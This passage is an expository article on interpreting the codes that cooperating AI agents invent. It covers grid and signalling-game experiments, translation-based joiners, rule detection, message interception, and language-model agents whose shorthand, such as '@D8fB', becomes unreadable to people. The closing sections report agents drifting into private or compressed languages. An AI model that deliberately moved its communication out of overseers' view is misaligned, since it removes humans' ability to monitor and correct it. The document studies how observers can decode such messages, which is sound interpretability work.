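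The arm that sees the target can send one of four messages, or two bits, at each step. In one version a hand-written rule chose the message, and in another the agents had to develop their own code. Chauhan and Bera ran each version 25 times. They report the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the runs, because the results fell into two clusters:

| Messages | Success, interquartile mean | Success, ordinary mean |
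|---|---|---|
| Hand-written code, 2 bits | 1.000 | 0.936 |
| Learned code, 2 bits | 0.482 | 0.562 |
| None | 0.368 | 0.494 |

The difference between the learned code and silence is small enough to be chance. The learned and hand-written codes both had four messages, so a lack of capacity can't explain why the learned one did so much worse. Chauhan and Bera tried two other ways to learn discrete messages. The better one reached an ordinary mean of 0.691, still well below the hand-written code.

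To find out what had gone wrong, Chauhan and Bera started a new set of runs from agents that had already trained with the hand-written code. These agents could respond to useful messages but had never had to choose any. The ordinary mean rose from 0.562 to 0.857, and 16 of the 25 runs improved. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because these agents had also learned how to move the bar and had trained for twice as long in total. But it shows that the agents could learn a good two-bit code and keep using it. Chauhan and Bera conclude that the ordinary runs failed because the agents never discovered one.

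An observer who assumed that a typical team of this kind was optimal would look for the target in messages that may have hardly any effect. The observer should therefore check how well a team performs before trying to decode it. This is easy in the grid game. If all starts and goals are equally likely, a perfect team on a five-by-five board needs $3\tfrac{1}{3}$ moves per episode on average, so an observer can detect wasted moves by counting.

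### Codes that only one team can use

A code that performs well is not necessarily predictable. In the task with the drone and the ground vehicle, where learned codes work very well, Chauhan and Bera tested whether separately trained teams could understand each other. They paired the drone from each of 25 training runs with the vehicle from every other run, which gives 600 ordered pairs. Agents from the same run succeeded in 98.0 per cent of episodes, and agents from different runs in 14.4 per cent. The hand-written program that ignores messages did better than the mismatched pairs, succeeding in 24 per cent.

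If the codes differed only in their labels, a suitable relabelling should have closed most of this gap. Chauhan and Bera tried a single relabelling for each pair, and also a separate one for each of four contexts, as their theorem about optimal codes allows. As a control, they used a shuffled version that should have destroyed any real match between the codes:

| Relabelling | Share of the gap recovered | 95% confidence interval |
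|---|---|---|
| One for all contexts | 17.3% | 12.6% to 22.6% |
| One for each context | 14.7% | 10.2% to 19.6% |
| Shuffled control | 8.6% | 3.9% to 13.7% |

Even the best relabelling left at least 77 per cent of the gap. Part of the reduction was probably an artefact, because the shuffled control also reduced the gap.

Reusing a dictionary across runs also worked poorly. Chauhan and Bera fitted one to a single run, where it predicted the correct sector 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with 44.5 per cent for always guessing the most common sector. On other runs its accuracy fell to 27.1 per cent, or 41.6 per cent after relabelling.

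According to the theorem, all optimal codes for a suitable task are relabellings of one another. Chauhan and Bera argue that the experiment doesn't refute this, because the task can't test it properly. Episodes end as soon as the vehicle reaches the goal, so almost no steps fall into the later contexts. The four contexts averaged about 1,270, 485, 9 and 2 steps per pair. Two of the four relabellings were therefore fitted to almost no data, and mostly to noise.

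This may explain why separate relabellings did slightly worse than a single one. It explains less well why both did so badly, since the two well-filled contexts contain over 99 per cent of the steps. A simpler explanation may be that the theorem applies only to optimal codes, and only when the message budget binds. The budget hardly mattered in this task, so the theorem gives little reason to expect a single code. Some of the failures may also be unrelated to codes, because an unfamiliar drone can lead a vehicle into situations it never met in training, as happened to the cooks in OvercookedV2.

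### Close to optimal

Near-optimal codes can be far more varied than optimal ones. In the card game with two messages, the best code names the colour and earns 0.95. The next best division of the cards singles out one of the four kinds and earns 0.75. So if the speaker never chooses at random and the team earns more than 0.75, its code must name the colour. Chauhan and Bera prove that, when their theorem's conditions hold, there is always such a margin between the best code and the next best. If a team falls short of the best score by more than this margin, its score no longer determines its code. A team that earns 0.7 may be naming the colour to a careless listener or singling out one kind of card for a careful one.

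Machine learning researchers study a similar problem using the Rashomon set, the set of models whose performance is within a chosen distance of the best. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) measures how many such models there are and how much they differ in their predictions and in the input features they rely on. The difference in features is closest to the problem with codes, because two teams can succeed equally often while their messages depend on different things.

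The number of candidates can grow very quickly as the observer relaxes its assumption. Take Lewis's game with 25 equally likely states, and suppose the observer has seen that the 25 signals are equally common and that each leads to a different act. If the speaker never chooses at random, it must have one signal for each state. The record looks the same whichever signal goes with which state, so the observer can narrow down the code only by assuming something about how often the team succeeds:

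| Assumed success rate | Codes that fit the record |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| At least 92% | 301 |
| At least 88% | 4,901 |
| At least 84% | 118,751 |

The 300 codes that join the list at 92 per cent each swap two signals, so the listener gets two of the 25 states wrong. An observer who assumed perfect play would misread only those two signals, but couldn't tell which two they were.

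## What further observations could separate the remaining codes

An observer who could see the states in that 25-state game would find the two swapped signals as soon as the speaker used one of them. Anyone who can see the emergencies can tell codes X and Y apart just as easily, because during a gas leak a speaker using code X sends $a$ and one using code Y sends $b$.

The speaker therefore follows either X or Y, and the ambiguity arises because the observer lacks the evidence to tell which. Quine thought that some questions about meaning have no fact to find, so no evidence could settle them. A simple version of this in signalling games is a speaker who tosses a coin to choose between $a$ and $b$. The two messages don't differ in meaning, so no further observation could reveal a difference.

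### Seeing what the agents see

X and Y use different messages only for gas leaks and floods, which make up two fifths of the rounds, so an observer who sees the situations needs 2.5 rounds on average to tell the two codes apart. Learning a whole code from scratch takes about 11 rounds on average, because the observer has to see all five situations at least once. The observer can also recognize the coin-tossing speaker, which sometimes sends $a$ and sometimes $b$ during a fire.

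How much the observer learns from seeing an agent's observations depends on which agent it is. In the emergency game, the listener sees only the message, so access to its observations adds nothing to the record. In the grid game, the listener's starting cell is enough to identify the goal, because the observer can trace the complete list of moves from there. This works even if the listener didn't take a shortest route, and even on the board that wraps round. On a five-by-five board with 25 equally likely goals, the observer needs about 95 episodes on average to see every goal.

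### Learning a code in order to join the team

Before they took up partial information, Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Learning Translations*, studied a learner that can see both agents' observations. They named its task the Cooperative Language Acquisition Problem. Each entry in the learner's data has the form $(o^s_t, m_t, o^r_t, a^r_t)$: what the speaker saw, the message, what the listener saw and what the listener did. From these data the learner has to build a "joiner" that can replace agent $k$ in the team. The joiner's policy $\pi_J$ should satisfy

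$$\pi_J \in \arg\max_{\pi'} R\big(\{\pi'\} \cup \Pi^{-k}\big),$$

where $\Pi^{-k}$ is the rest of the team and $R$ is the average total reward. In other words, the joiner needs a best response to its new partners. It has to play well from the first episode, because Cope and McBurney wanted a method for cases where practising with the team would disrupt its work.

They compared two methods. The first is imitation learning, which trains one network to predict the speaker's message from its observation and another to predict the listener's action from its observation and the message. The second, Emergent Communication pretraining and Translation Learning, has three steps:

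1. Train a new team from scratch in the same environment. It develops a code of its own.
2. For speaking, take each recorded observation of the speaker and compute the message that the new team would have sent. Then train a translator to turn this into the message that the real team sent.
3. For listening, train a second translator in the opposite direction, from the real team's message to the one that the new team would have sent in the speaker's place.

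Each direction has its own translator because two agents can use different codes when they talk to each other, as the agents with reversed meanings did. Step 3 requires the speaker's private observations for every recorded message. An observer with partial information would first need a decoder to infer those observations.

They first tested the methods on a five-by-five grid with three agents. Each agent knew roughly where another agent's goal was, to within one cell, but could see its own only from a neighbouring cell. With data from 100 episodes, both kinds of joiner did as well as the agent they replaced. Cope and McBurney then kept only the data in which that agent was in the first two columns. The imitator became much worse and the translator did not. The imitator had no examples to copy for the other columns, whereas the translator had already learned to move around the whole board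 in step 1. (Elimination also needs varied starting cells, but for a different reason.)

The second test was a driving game in which two agents had to reach goals that only their partners knew. The translator did better with little data and the imitator with a lot. But when the researchers put a heavily penalized pit in the middle, the imitator's performance dropped sharply, even with 1,000 episodes of data. The original team had learned to avoid the pit, so the data contained few examples of what to do near it.

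In a final test, Cope and McBurney collected data from a person who steered both vehicles for 70 episodes. The person had sent no messages, so the researchers added them by treating each vehicle's action as an order from the other. A human player then had to find a goal by following orders such as "Accelerate", without knowing whether a translator, an imitator or a random program was sending them. Only the translator's messages helped. The orders were in English, so the player had nothing to decode, and the experiment tested whether the joiner could speak a readable language.

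A joiner can play perfectly with a translation that is often wrong. Suppose the team uses code Y, in which $a$ means there is a fire or a flood. The joiner's own code, X, uses $a$ for fires and $b$ for floods, so when the joiner hears $a$, its listening translator has to guess between the two and will be wrong half the time. The joiner leaves the building either way, so its success with the team is weak evidence that it has recovered what the speaker saw.

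### Searching for rules

An observer who can see the speaker's inputs still has to describe what the inputs that produce the same message have in common. A list is enough when the inputs are five emergencies, but the observer needs some way to summarize them when they are thousands of images.

Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, automated this step for messages that consist of several symbols. An analyst first lists the attributes that an image may have, such as the shapes in it. The algorithm then works as follows:

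1. Sort the images by the value of one attribute, and collect the messages for each value.
2. Within each group, find the positions in the message where the symbol is always the same.
3. If several positions vary together from group to group, treat them as one pattern.
4. Discard positions that have the same symbol in every group, because they distinguish nothing.

Vanderplaetse and colleagues applied it to a version of Lewis's game in which the speaker describes an image and the listener picks it out from several candidates. They trained ten speakers and ten listeners together. One set of images showed two shapes, each one of five kinds, in one of four spatial relationships, which gave 100 combinations.

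In the version described in most detail, each message had ten symbols, seven of which never changed. The other three carried partial information about the shapes. Empty squares and crosses shared a pattern. If one shape was a filled square and the other a filled circle, the message indicated that both were filled but not which was which. No pattern conveyed how the shapes were arranged. Listeners in this version chose the right image only 23.5 per cent of the time, and the algorithm also helps explain why.

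The second set contained photographs of people, animals and round objects such as pizzas and wheels. The listeners were right about 95 per cent of the time on these, but the speakers did not send similar messages for images with similar attributes. The algorithm found 12 to 25 rules for each speaker. Many of one speaker's rules matched a whole string of symbols to a single attribute value, such as skateboarding, and no part of the string had a meaning by itself.

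Accuracy is high even though the messages have so little relation to the listed attributes, which suggests that they may depend on something the analysts did not list, such as the background colour. Vanderplaetse and colleagues acknowledge that attributes are hard to define for complex images, and they found that the algorithm doesn't always separate overlapping attributes. If every filled shape in the data were also large, further searching could not establish whether a symbol meant "filled" or "large". The observer would need an image of a shape that was one but not the other.

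Another way to connect messages with inputs is to look inside the agents. *没有人类教授语言，没有预设交流规则，AI智能体可自发形成一套词汇体系* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes agents that researchers in Brussels and Namur designed to invent words for what their sensors measure. The agents developed shared vocabularies on 37 datasets, from wine chemistry to bird images. Unlike most neural networks, these agents link each word to a prototype of a concept, which is linked directly to the sensor data, so a person can analyse what the word means.

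### Replacing a message

The algorithm of Vanderplaetse and colleagues uses only the speaker's inputs and messages, so it would find the same rules if the listener ignored every message. An observer who can interfere with the channel can check whether the listener uses the messages. Cope and McBurney describe the simplest test, which is to block the messages and see whether the team's reward falls. They take a fall as a sign of communication, assuming that the agents show what Lowe and colleagues called positive signalling (the speaker's messages depend on what it observes) and positive listening (the listener's actions depend on the messages).

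Replacing one message with another reveals more. In the emergency game, the observer can intercept $a$ and deliver $b$ or $c$ instead. The listener still leaves the building after $b$ but switches to act 2 after $c$. After a few such trials the observer knows the listener's whole rule.

The observer can't distinguish codes X and Y by choosing the messages, because the listener's rule is the same in both. A message the observer chooses no longer depends on the situation, so the listener's reply contains no information about the speaker's code. The observer learns that $a$ and $b$ are synonyms for the listener, but the two messages may still mean different things to someone who knows how the speaker chooses between them.

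In the grid game, the listener responds differently to different messages, so an observer can remove much of the ambiguity by sending messages itself. An observer that only watches is left with all $16!$ codes on the four-by-four board that wraps round. Suppose the listener stops when it reaches the cell a message stands for and finds no goal there. The observer sends one message, waits for the listener to stop, and sends a second. The listener's next moves show how far the second cell is from the first, and in which direction. After comparing one message with each of the other fifteen, the observer knows where all sixteen goals lie relative to one another.

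The observer still doesn't know where the map belongs on the board. The map fits in 16 positions, one for each cell that the first message might stand for, so 16 codes remain out of about 21 trillion. If the observer saw the listener's cell once, it could eliminate all but one of these codes.

To separate X from Y by interfering, the observer has to change the speaker's situation. For example, it could stage a gas leak and see which message follows. This gives the same evidence as watching real emergencies, but the observer doesn't have to wait for a rare one.

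### Changing the task

If the observer can't see or stage the emergencies, it may still be able to change how the team must respond, for example by requiring breathing masks for a fire or a gas leak.

Whether this reveals anything about the old code depends on who adapts. Suppose the speaker keeps its code and only the listener learns the new task. The listener always knows when to choose act 2. For the other four emergencies, it also has to decide whether to bring the equipment, and it can decide correctly every time only if the speaker's groups match the new task. Otherwise it is right half the time, and the team's average reward is $0.8 \times \tfrac12 + 0.2 = 0.6$. The observer could try three such tasks:

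| How the speaker uses $a$ and $b$ | Equipment for fire and gas leak | Equipment for fire and flood | Equipment for fire and bomb threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for fire and gas leak, the other for flood and bomb threat (X) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| One for fire and flood, the other for gas leak and bomb threat (Y) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| One for fire and bomb threat, the other for gas leak and flood | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
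| Tosses a coin | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A task that earns a reward of 1.0 identifies the groups, and the listener's choice of equipment then shows which label belongs to which group. If all three tasks earn 0.6, there are no groups to identify. The observer needs to know the team's reward because a listener that has to guess may still respond differently to $a$ and $b$.

The test fails if the speaker also learns the new task. Three messages are enough for each task, so a team that retrains completely can score 1.0 in every column. A speaker that used code Y would switch to code X's groups. The observer could then read the new messages but would learn nothing more about the old ones.

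A change in how often the emergencies occur avoids this problem, because neither agent has to learn anything. The observer only has to count messages. In a dry season with no floods, the message that covered floods, $a$ or $b$, appears in a quarter of the rounds and the other in half, while a speaker that tosses a coin still uses both equally often. The observer can work out which message covers each of the other emergencies in the same way, if those also become rarer and it knows when the frequencies change.

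### Messages that begin in English

Agents built on language models start with a human language instead of meaningless symbols, and recent experiments have examined what happens to that language when the agents work together for many rounds.

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for such experiments. Schmidt Sciences' *AI agents evolve their own languages* (2026), a post by three of the researchers, describes the main task. A Veyru, a cube-shaped alien that emits sounds and colours, has fallen ill on Earth. A stranger who is with it knows nothing about Veyru medicine and calls a doctor who does. The stranger has to describe the patient's symptoms and its response to treatment, and the doctor has to give instructions. The patient gets worse if they take too long. The platform also includes other tasks, such as a "Spot the Differences" game.

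The agents began in plain English and developed a shorthand over repeated rounds, though nobody had told them to encode their messages. According to the news report *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), one instruction shrank from a full sentence to the five characters "@D8fB", which the other agent still understood and acted on.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that agents developed a new language only when they were under pressure to communicate efficiently, ran on strong models, and could agree on conventions in a "postmortem" stage between rounds. New agents then learned the language from usage alone, even when they ran on weaker models that could not have invented it.

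The new agents' success suggests that the shorthand is regular enough to learn, but they had advantages over an outside observer. They had the private information that went with their roles in the rescue, and they needed to learn only what mattered for the task.

### A new language or encoded English

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that the languages are compositional, which means that the parts of a message contribute to its meaning and the agents can build new forms from existing parts. They also describe the languages as too far from English for people to understand. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) studies the shorthand that models evolve when they are rewarded more for correct answers in fewer symbols, and it emphasizes continuity with human language. The models have already absorbed human grammar, mathematical notation and common abbreviations. Their shorthand drops words that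 carry little information and keeps symbols that are useful for reasoning, so the paper doesn't regard it as a language that arose independently of humans.

People's inability to read a text doesn't show which code it uses. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) finds that even in ordinary English, frontier models overuse constructions known to slow readers down, such as rare word sequences and verbs made from nouns. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, an arxiviq summary of work by Zhu, Peng and colleagues, describes text that models compress for other models. The compressed text took up to 72.1 per cent less space and kept 99.5 per cent of the meaning. People couldn't read it, but models of other kinds could, without any training on it. The text therefore probably draws on knowledge the models already share rather than on private conventions.

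A more exact test is to compare how the shorthand and the English messages it replaced group situations, counting paraphrases as one message. If the shorthand only abbreviates English, the groups should be the same and only the labels should differ. If the agents have begun to group situations differently, no dictionary from the shorthand to the earlier English will be complete. Compositional structure doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because abbreviated English would have it too.

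A known starting language gives the observer evidence that meaningless symbols do not. An observer who has recorded every round can trace a short form back through longer ones to a readable sentence, and may find the conventions explained in the postmortems. An observer who sees only the last rounds lacks this evidence.

The other is a reason to prefer some meanings before observing any behaviour. Suppose the speaker in the emergency game uses the word "fumes" in place of $a$. Fires and gas leaks produce fumes but floods do not, so the observer might judge this word nine times as likely under code X as under code Y. If it considered the codes equally likely before, it should now be 90 per cent sure of X, and no record of messages and acts would change that figure.

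An observer also can't tell from the record that a word has changed its meaning. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) reports that agents in a study by the start-up Emergence, which ran on Claude, Gemini, Grok and other models, developed shorthand and gave existing words new meanings. People couldn't understand up to half of their messages. An observer who sees "@D8fB" knows it needs decoding, but may read "fumes" in its usual sense.
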